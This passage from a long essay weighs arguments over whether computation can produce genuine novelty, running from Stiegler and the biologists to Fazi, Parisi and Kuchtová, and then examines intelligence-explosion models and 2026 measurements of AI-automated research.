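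The co-authors grant that faster machines and larger databases let computers sort and process far more, but they hold that human work produces meaning that is not in the data or in any combination an algorithm makes of it. Their scientific example is Galileo's principle of inertia, which states that a body keeps its speed if no force acts on it. Nobody had ever seen this happen, because friction slows everything that rolls or slides on Earth. Galileo proposed the principle as a limiting case that makes ordinary motion intelligible, and the co-authors think it obvious that he could not have derived it from data. Their political example is equality between the sexes, which did not follow from the facts of any earlier society. People laid it down as a principle and then changed their institutions to fit. The co-authors consider this kind of thinking an ordinary part of human activity.

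In one sense the Galileo example proves too little. No finite set of observations logically implies a law about all bodies, so Galileo had to go beyond the data to reach his law, as does any program that fits a curve. Suppose a block starts sliding at 2 metres per second. If the coefficient of friction, which measures how strongly a surface resists sliding, is 0.1, the block stops after about 2 metres. At 0.01 it slides about 20 metres, and at 0.001 about 200. A program given these figures could extrapolate to zero friction and predict that the block would never stop.

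The program would get there, however, only because someone had already made friction a separate variable. Aristotle's followers saw the same carts slow down, but they took rest to be the natural state of heavy bodies on the ground, so they saw no need for a special cause. Galileo changed what counted as the normal case and what counted as a disturbance. This reading fits well with the view of Longo and colleagues that phase spaces are not found ready-made in nature and that inventing the right one is among a physicist's hardest tasks. On this reading, the example is about choosing the variables used to describe the data. It doesn't show that a program could never choose them, since the co-authors only assert that a computer works within predetermined possibilities.

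### Why algorithms might not be agents

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), the computer scientist Andrea Roli, the biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger, and Kauffman try to supply the missing reason. They use the psychologist James Gibson's term "affordance" for an opportunity or obstacle that the surroundings present to an agent with goals. Stairs afford climbing, and a locked door prevents entry. They argue that organisms can discover new affordances but algorithms cannot.

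Their example is an engine block, which can drive a car, serve as the chassis of a tractor, hold down papers, store wine bottles in its cylinders or crack coconuts on its corners. Nobody can deduce that it cracks coconuts from its use as a paperweight, because a paperweight only needs to be heavy. A planning program could find the coconut use if its programmer had entered the facts that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners can break fragile things, and that coconuts are breakable. Without those facts, it would never find the use, however long it searched. Learning from statistics does not help, they say, because a program that keeps improving engine blocks as paperweights will never discover that they can crack coconuts.

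They compare an algorithm's world to a box of LEGO bricks, which fit together in countless ways but only by their studs. Someone with sticky tape and a knife can join the bricks at any angle or cut them into new shapes, so no set of rules covers what she can build. They call this kind of improvisation jury-rigging, and they state flatly that "algorithms cannot jury-rig".

The planner is a fair example of older AI, in which programmers wrote down the categories. A language model acquires its categories from text, and it can connect an engine block with a coconut although no programmer made an entry for either. Roli and colleagues partly allow for this, since they say only that an algorithm cannot find properties that were not "at least implicitly" in its starting description. But that qualification makes their claim very hard to test, because a critic can say afterwards that whatever a program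 came up with was there implicitly, and could say the same of a person who had read the same books.

Their deeper reason is that an algorithm has no goals of its own. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, develops this by comparing a computer with a single cell. The cell's enzymes build proteins and fats. The proteins fold properly only in the cell's regulated fluid, and the membrane that regulates this fluid is made of such proteins and fats. Each part helps produce the others, which is called autopoiesis, or self-making. A cell that stops doing this work dies, so food and poison matter to it. A program, by contrast, can sit on a disk for ten years and then run as before. Jaeger concludes that a program's goals always come from the people who built or use it.

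Jaeger also contrasts small and large worlds, terms he takes from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a small world, such as chess, someone has defined every possible problem. Organisms live in a large world, where they must first work out what the problem is. Jaeger argues that no algorithm can do this in general. To search for what is relevant, it would need a defined set of candidates, but defining that set requires already knowing what is relevant. Yet bacteria can tell food from poison, as he says himself, because they have inherited mechanisms that evolved. Natural selection produced these mechanisms without anyone having to work out beforehand what was relevant. Training a model is partly similar, because it keeps adjustments that worked, although people choose what counts as working.

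A commenter on the LessWrong post *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* disputed the claim that AI systems lack a history of their own, arguing that this history is just memory and that language models have plenty of it in their weights and in the text of the current conversation. That answers the claim about history, but Jaeger would still point out that the model does not make or repair the machine that stores its weights.

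Jaeger concedes more than the joint chapter does. He accepts that some rewriting systems contain operations that change the system's own rules, and that these can reproduce the circular organisation of living things in a simulation. Calling computers rewriting systems therefore doesn't show that their rules must stay fixed. He relies instead on the facts that present AI systems are not built this way and that a simulated cell still would not manufacture its own hardware. He concludes that true artificial agency is extremely unlikely rather than impossible.

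Even if he is right about agency, that would not mean algorithms produce nothing new, because a person can supply the goal and a machine without goals can find an unexpected way to reach it. Roli and colleagues maintain that evolution stays open-ended only because organisms pursue goals of their own, but the swim bladder began with water in a fish's lung, without the fish trying to float.

### Counting the possible texts

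A simple count helps to show what the argument about prestated spaces can establish. Take a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces, including single characters, so that it can spell any word. A text of 1,000 pieces involves 1,000 choices among 50,000 options, which gives

50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁶⁹⁹

possible texts. Anyone can define this set before the model runs, so the model does work in a prestated space. But every human essay of that length is in the same set, including essays that nobody has written yet and a page in which Galileo explains inertia. If belonging to a prestated space made a text unoriginal, no one could write an original page.

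The biologists can accept this without giving up much. The set of strings contains every essay without showing which ones are important, roughly as the set of possible particle positions includes a swim bladder without showing that it is important. The biologists' opponents then have to explain how anyone finds the few texts worth reading. Checking every string would take far too long, since a computer that had checked a billion billion every second since the Big Bang would have got through fewer than 10³⁶. Writers and language models must both have some way to go almost directly to a tiny part of the space.

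A machine can recognise success in some kinds of text, such as formal proofs. Even a proof that surprises every mathematician meets a standard that existed beforehand. The biological argument has little force for such texts, because the dispute is only about how good the search is. The argument has more force when the standard also changes. A scholar in 1500 who read a page on inertia would probably have judged it false, and people came to see its merit by changing their idea of what motion is. Counting strings cannot settle whether a machine can take part in that kind of change, because that depends on what its words mean to it and to its readers.

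### Tools, experiments and conversation

The picture of a closed space fits a model that only continues a text from what it learned in training, but it is less convincing when the model can use tools. Suppose a model proposes a chemical compound, a laboratory makes and tests it, and the result comes back as a line of text. The format of that line was fixed in advance, since it is made of the same 50,000 pieces as all the other text the model handles. But its content came from the compound. It was not in the training data, and rearranging those data might not have produced it. A robot arm could get new information in the same way by knocking a coconut against an engine block. Such a system can find out new things even though the format of its messages is fixed.

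Roli and colleagues nevertheless extend their limit to robots, and Jaeger gives the best reason for doing so. He says a program interacts with the world only through sensors and motors, and somebody else has decided how these translate events into symbols. If the laboratory reports only a compound's melting point, the program cannot learn from any number of reports that the smell was the interesting thing. A living cell makes its own receptors from its own proteins, and evolution can alter them. To escape its closed world, an algorithm would have to build its own hardware according to its own goals, and Jaeger thinks nobody knows how to make this happen.

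Human beings, however, inherit their senses too. Nobody can see X-rays, but physicists built instruments that turn them into pictures. A model that can write programs and send requests to a laboratory could similarly widen its range of inputs, for example by requesting a smell test as well as a melting point. A defender of Jaeger's view can answer that the physicists wanted to know about X-rays, whereas the model would request the test only because it served an aim that someone had given it. The case for Jaeger's view then depends mainly on goals, rather than on the fixed format of the symbols.

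People can also supply what the model lacks. During a long conversation, a chemist may read the model's suggestion, realise that she has been asking the wrong question and ask a new one. She then has a new aim that was in neither the model's training data nor her original plan. Jaeger can say that only the chemist acted as an agent, and he prefers to call such uses "intelligence augmentation". That is consistent with his biology, and it still allows a calculating machine to help the chemist find an aim she would not have found alone.

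## The reply that computation has its own incalculable side

Several philosophers have read the same authors as Stiegler and share his dislike of what companies do with data, yet they reject his claim that novelty lies outside calculation. Philosophers have drawn different conclusions from Gilles Deleuze, for example. Brian Massumi drew on him to argue that new things arise in sensation, while digital machines only run through routines arranged beforehand. Mácha (2025), in *The Mimesis of Difference*, uses Deleuze to describe art made with generative AI as a repetition that carries difference with it.

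In *Technics and Contingency*, Díaz Alva (2023) sorts the positions by where they locate contingency, the possibility that things might turn out otherwise. On what he calls the externality thesis, contingency reaches computers from outside, through their users, their faults or the society around them. He places Stiegler here because Stiegler expects the improbable to enter automated systems only when people invent something to add to them. On the internality thesis, a program contains some indeterminacy of its own even when it works perfectly. The media theorist Luciana Parisi and the philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi defend this view, both starting from a 1936 mathematical result.

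### The halting problem and Omega

A program halts if it finishes after a finite number of steps. A program that adds two numbers always halts, and one that starts at zero and keeps adding 1 never does. It is harder to tell whether a program halts if it goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. That program halts if and only if Christian Goldbach's 1742 conjecture is false, so a reliable test for halting would settle the conjecture.

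Alan Turing proved that no test works for all programs. He put the question slightly differently in his 1936 paper, and teachers now usually give the proof in this form:

1. Suppose someone has written a program called Tester. It takes the text of any program, together with any input, and always prints correctly whether that program would halt on that input.
2. A programmer uses Tester to write a second program, Contrary, which takes the text of a program and runs Tester to find out whether that program would halt if given its own text as input. If Tester prints "halts", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If Tester prints "runs forever", Contrary stops at once.
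3. The programmer now runs Contrary on its own text. If Tester prints that Contrary halts, Contrary loops forever. If Tester prints that Contrary runs forever, Contrary stops.
4. Tester is wrong in both cases, so nobody can have written it.

Programmers can still often show that a particular program halts, but Turing proved that no single method gives the right answer for every program. Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to nearly every question about what results programs produce.

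Gregory Chaitin, an American mathematician, later defined a number he called Omega, the probability that a program will halt if its bits are chosen by tossing a coin. Anyone who knew the first n binary digits of Omega could work out which programs of up to n bits halt, so no program can compute all the digits. A program that prints the first n digits must be roughly n bits long itself, and in that sense the digits are random.

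### Parisi on randomness inside programs

Parisi's *Contagious Architecture* (2013) is about the software that architects use to generate forms. She argues that algorithms select and transform data and are not passive lists of instructions. In a 2015 essay she turned to Chaitin. According to Díaz Alva, she reads Turing's incomputable as the point where computation has to stop, and Chaitin's randomness as something that accompanies the rules at every step. Her evidence is that data grow in volume between input and output, so the result no longer corresponds to the instructions. She concludes that critics of technology should stop treating calculation as a closed system.

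Chaitin's own mathematics does not support the inference from more data to more novelty. He measures the information in a string of symbols by the length of the shortest program that prints it. A program of a few lines can print a million digits of pi, so those digits contain no more information in Chaitin's sense than the program does. The same holds for the output of any program that runs without outside input. Nor does a program that adds two numbers contain a piece of Omega. And "random" here only means that no shorter description exists, which is also true of most long runs of coin tosses, so randomness alone does not make something a thought.

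Programs that take in data from outside are a different case, and Parisi's later essays are more useful here. In *Media Ontology and Transcendental Instrumentality*, Parisi (2019) envisions a "machine philosophy" that would arise within computational media. In *Critical Computation*, also from 2019, she describes machine learning as programming in reverse. The programmer supplies examples of the desired output and training finds a rule that produces them, whereas programmers used to write the rule and let the computer derive the output. Parisi compares this with abduction, which is forming a hypothesis from incomplete clues, as a detective does.

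Suppose a bank trains a program on the records of 100,000 loans. The program learns a rule for predicting defaults that nobody at the bank wrote and perhaps nobody there could state. This is a good answer to the old complaint that a computer returns only what its programmers put in, and it doesn't depend on Omega. But Stiegler could accept it. The bank chose the records and decided that it wanted fewer defaults. The program found a new way to predict them, but it didn't give anyone a new reason to lend.

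Parisi also hopes that the incomputable will embarrass companies that think they can calculate everything, but this seems unlikely. Turing's limit has applied to every computer ever built, and companies have still used computers to sell advertising. A company that wants to guess which of two films a viewer will choose doesn't need a method that works for all possible programs.

### Fazi on novelty from following rules

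In 1950 Turing proposed that a computer should count as intelligent if a questioner could not tell its answers from a person's. In *Can a machine think (anything new)?*, Fazi (2018) thinks that this made imitation the standard by which people have judged machines ever since. Researchers on computational creativity tend to praise a program for being unlike a machine, as when it improvises jazz or writes a moving speech. Fazi asks instead whether a computer could produce something new by doing exactly what its makers built it to do.

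Fazi's best example is Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. He had a fixed goal and found an efficient means to it, and nobody denies that this was inventive. People are less willing to call Deep Blue inventive, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by evaluating 200 million positions a second. Fazi attributes the difference to a belief that real thinking has to grow out of lived experience. She thinks machine thought is alien to ours rather than a poor copy of it.

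This reply is a fair challenge to Stiegler. He accepts that a machine can take over what Kant called the understanding, but he reserves decision for reason. Odysseus was reasoning only about means when he had himself tied to the mast. If that reasoning counts as new thought, a machine without aims of its own might produce new thought too. Stiegler would have to say that the plan was merely clever, or that what mattered was Odysseus's wish to hear the Sirens' song and live, which did not come from calculation.

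Fazi makes her positive case in *Contingent Computation* (2018), where she combines Turing's result with an earlier one by Kurt Gödel. Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic, and explicit enough for a machine to check proofs from it, leaves some true statements unprovable. A mathematician can add such a statement as a new axiom, but the enlarged system will have unprovable truths of its own. Fazi reads these theorems as evidence that formal systems are open, because there is always another axiom or another step to add, whereas most people take them as bad news about such systems. She then borrows Alfred North Whitehead's idea that reality consists of brief events, each of which settles something undetermined. For Fazi, every act of computing is such an event, and the infinity that no procedure can exhaust is what remains undetermined in it.

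Fazi (2024), in *Machines That Create*, adds that the contingency she means is "not randomness, unpredictability, unknowability, chaos, irrationality or chance", and that it does not come from glitches. She considers all computation generative, because a computation brings itself into being when it runs. She is unenthusiastic about systems such as ChatGPT, whose designers look for indeterminacy in data about the outside world, so she cannot use Parisi's argument from machine learning, although they once wrote together about randomness within algorithms.

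Fazi defines novelty so broadly that a pocket calculator adding two and three produces it, just as a program that proves a theorem does. She would probably accept this, since she wants to know what creation is before asking who or what can do it. But Stiegler never denied that a calculation is a real event, so on this definition the two do not disagree.

Undecidability is also less widespread than she suggests. The steps of an addition, for example, are fully determined. A language model performs a limited number of operations for each word or piece of a word it produces, and developers cap the length of its answers, so we know in advance that it will stop. If the model writes a program and runs it, there may be no general way to predict what the program will do, but this is also true of programs that people write.

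Hansen (2024), in *The Contingency of Process, or Why There Is No Computation-in-itself*, objects to Fazi from within Whitehead's philosophy. If computation is contingent because of its axioms, he argues, it would be contingent before it had ever taken place. A real computation needs hardware, electricity and data, and he thinks contingency belongs to the whole event. He prefers Longo's idea of looking for the incomputable in physical measurement. A thermometer reading of 20.1 degrees, for instance, covers every temperature between 20.05 and 20.15. Differences too small for the thermometer to detect may grow until they determine whether there is a storm, but they are missing from the number in the computer. Hansen counts this remainder as part of the act of computing. In the example, though, the unforeseen change happens in the weather while the program goes on calculating from 20.1, which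 puts Hansen closer to the biologists who worked with Stiegler than to Fazi.

### Incomputable and incalculable

Much of the reply to Stiegler is more persuasive because "incomputable" sounds like "incalculable." Incomputability in Turing's sense applies only to infinite collections, such as all programs or all the digits of Omega. Any finite text is computable, because a program can contain the text and print it. *Hamlet* is computable in this sense, which doesn't make it a lesser play. So neither a machine's poem nor a person's best idea is incomputable once it is written down.

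Stiegler calls something incalculable if nobody could have derived it from the records available at the time. *Hamlet* may well have been incalculable in 1590, although a computer can print it now. The infinite sequence of Omega's digits is incomputable, but learning one more digit would not change how anyone lives or thinks. Turing's theorem concerns what can be decided about programs, and it provides no way to distinguish a program's discoveries from its worthless output.

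The theorem does support the claim that programs can surprise their makers. No general method can predict what programs will do, so running them may be the only way to find out. In 1843, Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, had "no pretension to originate anything". Turing took her to mean that a machine can never surprise us, and replied that machines often surprised him. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Can computers surprise us?* objects that originality and surprise overlap only occasionally. A roulette wheel, for example, can surprise gamblers without originating anything.

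The theorem does not help Stiegler's defenders either. Gödel believed that mathematicians can use a kind of intuition to grasp truths that a given formal system cannot prove. Fazi rejects this view as too centred on humans. Nobody has shown that people can judge every program correctly, which Tester cannot do, so if incomputability were a limit on new thought, it might limit ours too.

### Hui on machines that use chance

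Yuk Hui, a philosopher who worked with Stiegler, takes a position between the two camps in *Recursivity and Contingency* (2019). He contrasts clockwork with recursive machines. In clockwork, one part pushes the next in a fixed order, so an accident such as a piece of grit can only do damage. A recursive machine feeds the result of each round into the next, and it can make use of accidents. According to passages that Díaz Alva quotes, Hui thinks such machines even need a steady supply of accidents, from which they can produce something new.

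A spam filter can learn to catch a trick that no programmer foresaw or wrote a rule against. Suppose someone sends an advertisement with "free" spelled "fr33", and it gets through. Users mark it as junk, the filter adjusts its weights, and the next such message goes to the junk folder. Some critics of computation miss this kind of learning because they think of computers as clockwork.

But Hui also says that these machines "domesticate" contingency, because they use the unexpected to improve their predictions. The filter has learned to recognise a new kind of junk, but its users still want the same thing from it. If the users came to enjoy the advertisements, they would change the standard themselves by marking different messages. Feedback therefore explains how a machine can change its behaviour without new instructions, but not where a new standard would come from.

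Díaz Alva objects that Hui treats the contingent as the improbable, and so looks for it in people's experience instead of in computation itself. Hui's narrower meaning has the advantage of being testable. An engineer can measure how often a filter fails on a new trick and how quickly it recovers, but it is hard to imagine what she could measure to detect Fazi's contingency.

### Derrida and the secret of generated texts

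Another reply draws on Derrida, Stiegler's teacher. In *The Incalculability of the Generated Text* (2024), Alžbeta Kuchtová of the Slovak Academy of Sciences applies Derrida's account of writing to language models. She begins with iterability, his term for a sign's capacity to be repeated. A word that could occur only once would mean nothing, because nobody could recognise it. Yet each time a word occurs, the setting is different, and the setting affects what it means. "I like you" means one thing at the end of a first date and another at the end of a job interview. No rule laid down beforehand covers every situation in which someone might read those words.

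Kuchtová disputes Stiegler's remark that digital text is "always identically repeatable", since its characters can be repeated exactly but its meaning can't. Derrida called the part of a text that escapes every reading its "secret", and Kuchtová argues that a machine-generated text has one just as a human text does.

She also argues that human writing is partly mechanical. Derrida had found a kind of machine in Rousseau's *Confessions*. When Rousseau apologises in writing, he displays his guilt again, which calls for another apology, and the text keeps affecting readers long after his death. Kuchtová concludes that no literature is purely human, so machine writing can't fall short of that standard. One of her examples is a 2020 book of poems whose named author, Liza Gennart, is a language model trained on Slovak literature.

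The argument about repetition is sound, but it applies to far too many texts. A shopping list means something different to a daughter who finds it in her mother's coat after the funeral. By Kuchtová's reasoning, the list has a secret too, and so does a bus timetable. If having a secret gives a text its value as literature, then both are literature, and she would need another standard to show that the Slovak poems are good. She also links the secret to Chaitin's Omega, but Omega has the same digits for everyone, while the secret exists only because readers and situations differ.

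Some of the secret may also come from the reader. The linguist Emily Bender holds that language models handle only the form of language and that people imagine a mind behind the words. *Towards a Posthumanist Critique of Large Language Models* (Celis Bueno and Markelj, 2024) discusses her criticism at length. In *Does Writing have a Future?*, Gunkel accepts that the models do not understand what they write. He answers that readers make the meaning of human texts too, as Roland Barthes argued in "The Death of the Author", so generated texts are not at a disadvantage.

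Gunkel's answer allows generated texts to have meaning, but credits the reader for it. How much credit the reader deserves depends on how many readings the text rules out. A coherent poem about a flooded village rules out far more than tea leaves, in which a fortune-teller can see almost anything. A researcher could test what the text contributes by giving one group the poem and another the same lines in random order, then comparing their readings. If both groups' readings were equally rich, most of the richness would come from the readers. If the intact poem produced richer readings, the text would have contributed something, though part of that might come from the human poems in the training data.

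### What Stiegler's side can answer

Some of Kuchtová's criticism fits Martin Heidegger better than Stiegler. Heidegger thought that genuine writing comes from the hand and distrusted even the typewriter. Stiegler held that all thinking depends on artefacts, so he was not defending a human origin free of technology. As Celis Bueno and Markelj point out, he extended Derrida's argument about writing to technology in general.

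Stiegler also agreed that repetition produces difference, but in his example of the record played twice, the difference came from the listener. He would therefore ask who changes between one reading and the next. Kuchtová's argument works as long as readers bring their own memories to a text. Stiegler feared that such readers would become rare if people left reading and writing to machines, and unlimited possible meanings would be of little use to people who no longer looked for them.

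The two camps are closer on how companies use computing today. Díaz Alva grants that current systems tend towards prediction and closure, which partly justifies people's fears. Kuchtová calls the commercial control of data a real problem, but blames it on political failure and denies that it is essential to AI. Stiegler had likewise said that engineers could build algorithms differently. Kuchtová suggests using language models to translate from small languages and to produce texts in endangered ones, for example in parts of Brazil and northern Turkey. Stiegler would judge such a project by whether people began to write in the language again or let the program do it for them.

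Fazi and Stiegler disagree about what counts as new. Fazi rejects the idea that technology is an extension of human beings, and she looks for novelty that people might not even recognise. For Stiegler, something new has to enter the knowledge that people share and change what they do. Suppose a program prints an important proof among billions of lines that nobody ever reads. On Fazi's account the proof is already something new, while on Stiegler's it isn't until somebody finds it and takes it up.

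## The view that intelligence can be scaled and can improve itself

The best-known argument that machines will one day far outthink people depends on whether a machine can build a better machine, not on what counts as a new thought. If it can, and the new machine is even better at building machines, then more computing might bring more of every kind of thinking, including the kind Stiegler thought calculation could not produce.

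### Good, Kurzweil and Bostrom

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the Second World War, set out the argument for self-improving machines in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

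Good's first step is hard to dispute, because it follows from his definition. But an intelligence explosion does not "unquestionably" follow. Suppose the first machine scores 100 and designs one that scores 150, but each later generation adds only half as much as the one before. The scores run 150, 175, 187.5 and so on, and never reach 200. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, object to Good on these grounds, arguing that if ideas become harder to find, machines can take over all the research without any explosion.

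Good's argument depends on the gains from one round of improvement helping to produce the gains of the next. It doesn't require a lone program that rewrites its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a feedback process that can run through a whole research organisation, including its AI agents, people, automated tests and data centres.

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil argued from history in "The Law of Accelerating Returns" (2001) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He observed that people use each generation of tools to make the next, as engineers use computers to lay out the circuits of new chips. He plotted how much computing a thousand dollars would buy over the twentieth century, through electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each technology improved slowly, then quickly, then levelled off, but by then another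 had always taken over, so the combined curve kept climbing. This is a good answer to the objection that every technology reaches a limit, since Kurzweil accepts that each technology does and denies only that the series does. He expected a "singularity" around 2045, by which he meant change too fast for unaided people to follow, not a quantity becoming infinite.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the most careful version of the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). In his account, the speed at which a system gets more intelligent equals the skilled design effort going into it (optimisation power) divided by its resistance to improvement (recalcitrance). While people do most of the designing, optimisation power grows about as fast as they can hire and train more people. Once the system does most of it, every improvement also adds to the effort behind the next one. A company with one program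 as good as its best researcher could run as many copies as it had chips for, at whatever speed the chips allowed. *The Coming Intelligence Explosion*, a recent restatement of the case, puts the growth of AI "cognitive labor" at hundreds of times that of human cognitive labour.

Bostrom also considered, with reservations, an argument from evolution. The argument is that natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it too. If the biologists' account of the swim bladder is right, it gives this argument some support, because it also describes something new arising from a process without foresight.

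### A model of the growth

A short equation shows where the disagreement lies:

dI/dt = kIʳ

Here I is the system's intelligence, however one measures it, dI/dt is how fast it grows, and k is a constant. The exponent r expresses how strongly intelligence speeds up growth. If r is 0, intelligence doesn't affect the speed. If r is 1, a system twice as intelligent improves twice as fast, and if r is 2, it improves four times as fast.

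For any r other than 1, and a starting value of 1, the solution is

I¹⁻ʳ = 1 + (1 − r)kt

For r = 1 it is I = eᵏᵗ, which is ordinary exponential growth. Taking k as 0.5 and time in years gives these values:

| Years | r = ½ | r = 1 | r = 1½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |
| 10 | 12.3 | 148 | – |

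With r below 1, intelligence keeps growing, but by a smaller percentage each year. With r above 1, it becomes infinite on a definite date. For r = 1½ the solution is I = 1/(1 − t/4)², which becomes infinite after four years. No real machine could do this, so the equation must stop applying before then, presumably because chips, electricity or time for experiments run out. Even so, a sixteenfold gain in the first three years would be an explosion by most people's standards.

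After a year the three systems stand at 1.56, 1.65 and 1.78, and someone using a rough measure might not be able to tell them apart. So people can look at the same early figures and honestly disagree about whether an explosion has begun.

Kurzweil's simplest calculation in the 2001 essay corresponds to r = 1, because he assumed that computing power is proportional to knowledge and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Bostrom worked through two cases. If the system supplies the design effort itself and recalcitrance stays constant, r is 1. If recalcitrance instead falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, r is 2.

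Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, thinks that r is low. In *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears*, he argued that the difficulty of designing a mind may grow faster than the designer's ability. If the total effort needed to reach intelligence level I grows as I², and a system at level I supplies effort at a rate proportional to I, then I² increases at a rate proportional to I, so I itself increases at a constant rate. The machine keeps improving itself indefinitely, but r = 0. If the effort needed grew only in proportion to I, r would be 1. Naam added that chip companies are already self-improving intelligences of a sort, since their thousands of engineers use computers to design better computers, and that they have not rapidly outpaced everyone else.

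Naam's example shows that a feedback loop can run for decades without an intelligence explosion. But it doesn't settle whether Bostrom is right, because people still do part of the work at a chip company, and his argument is about what happens once they no longer have to.

### What I measures

The value of r also depends on the scale used to measure capability. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the best score rises by the same number of points every year, growth is linear and r is 0. Cunningham and colleagues instead measure capability as e to the power of the score, so each extra point multiplies capability by about 2.7. On that scale, the same results show exponential growth and r is 1.

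They avoid part of the difficulty by measuring algorithmic efficiency, which has a natural unit. If researchers can train an equally good model with half the computing, efficiency has doubled. The training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years. But efficiency at reaching a given test score is very different from intelligence in Good's sense.

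Stiegler takes up Kevin Kelly's criticism of the ladder of intelligence. Kelly thinks that no single number can measure intelligence. In passages Stiegler quotes, he complains that technical people draw it like loudness in decibels, as one line rising from a small animal to a genius, as Bostrom does in *Superintelligence*. Kelly prefers a disc that spreads outwards from a common origin, with every living species at the rim. Bacteria and cockroaches are as highly evolved as people in the sense that their unbroken history of successful reproduction is just as long. People combine many kinds of thinking, but other animals are better at some of them. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, and even a pocket calculator is exceptionally good at arithmetic. Kelly expects engineers to invent kinds of thinking that don't exist in nature, as they invented the propeller and the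 fixed wing instead of copying birds.

This is a strong objection to talk of a machine that is simply "smarter", but a weaker one to the feedback argument, which only requires a machine to be good at improving AI systems. A program that is bad with acorns could still find cheaper ways to train its successor. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this in their model by separating narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The narrow ones could accelerate while the broad ones lag behind. The economics blog Noahpinion describes something like this today. Its writer says that superhuman machine intelligence has certainly arrived, "and yet…the world remains much the same."

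Stiegler replied that Kelly had listed functions and overlooked the social side of a faculty. A function, such as deduction or long-term memory, can belong to one brain or one device. It becomes knowledge only if people record what they think in artefacts that others can study, and have institutions in which to argue about it. A calculator can add faster than an accountant, but reliable accounts also require ledgers, rules about what counts as income, auditors, and courts that hear disputes. In Stiegler's view, Kelly's account of artificial flight describes exosomatization without recognising it.

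If Stiegler is right, intelligence is partly a property of whole societies and their archives. A defender of I. J. Good can accept this and answer that AI systems also write and read records. A laboratory might run thousands of agents that keep notes and review one another's results, and together they would at least outwardly resemble an institution. Researchers can study whether such agents would correct one another as a scientific community does. The most detailed attempt so far, by a team at Princeton and elsewhere, gave a discouraging result.

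### Measurements from 2026

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the tasks to a model. The model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, though a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. METR then found that Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by Anthropic, could work for "at least" 16 hours. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, that was about as much as METR could measure without new tasks, so precise measurements stop where the argument about r becomes interesting.

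Horizons doubled about every seven months over the longer run, and about every four months most recently. A shrinking doubling time is consistent with r above 1 but doesn't prove it, because the equation describes a system that improves by its own efforts, and AI companies were also buying more chips and hiring more people. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the computing used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that staff at the leading companies doubled or tripled annually from 2023 to 2025. Finding r would require separating the machines' contribution from the effect of this spending.

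In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic tries to measure directly how much AI contributes to its research and development. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains. At level 0, AI plays no part. At level 3 it does large portions of a task under close direction, at level 4 it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and at level 5 it finds the problem, solves it and deploys the solution by itself. Anthropic rated its work using internal records such as Slack messages. The share at level 4, where Claude "leads", rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none had reached level 5.

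Anthropic notes that it used its own models to do the rating, so Claude was in effect rating its own work. The share of work led by AI also doesn't measure how fast research advances. If agents make small experiments so easy that a team runs ten times as many, that share will rise even if the extra experiments produce no new knowledge. Speeding up one stage doesn't speed up the whole project by the same amount. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code had become the constraint at the company. If writing code took 80 hours of a 100-hour project and reviewing it took 20, a machine that wrote code instantly would make the project only five times as fast.

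OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September and updated on 18 November, estimates how often coding agents complete research tasks by themselves. Between March and October, success rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks that would take four to eight hours. Success varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 per cent of those that involved launching one, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

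Naam argued in September, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, that OpenAI's models were making no progress on real research tasks. OpenAI's November figures count against that claim. But Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports the company's warning that part of the improvement may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate. As people learn which tasks an agent does well, they will give it more of them, and its success rate will rise even if the agent stays the same.

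### An estimate of the feedback

Cunningham and colleagues model a feedback loop in which better algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems add to the research effort, and more research effort yields better algorithms. They multiply the strengths of these links. If the product is above 1, progress will keep accelerating even without more people or chips, and if it is below 1, the acceleration will fade.

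They set the strength of the last link, from research effort to better algorithms, at 1 because both have been growing about threefold a year. For the first link, they estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points on Epoch's index. The loop would therefore sustain itself if those 4.5 points were enough to double research effort, an increase of roughly 15 per cent per point.

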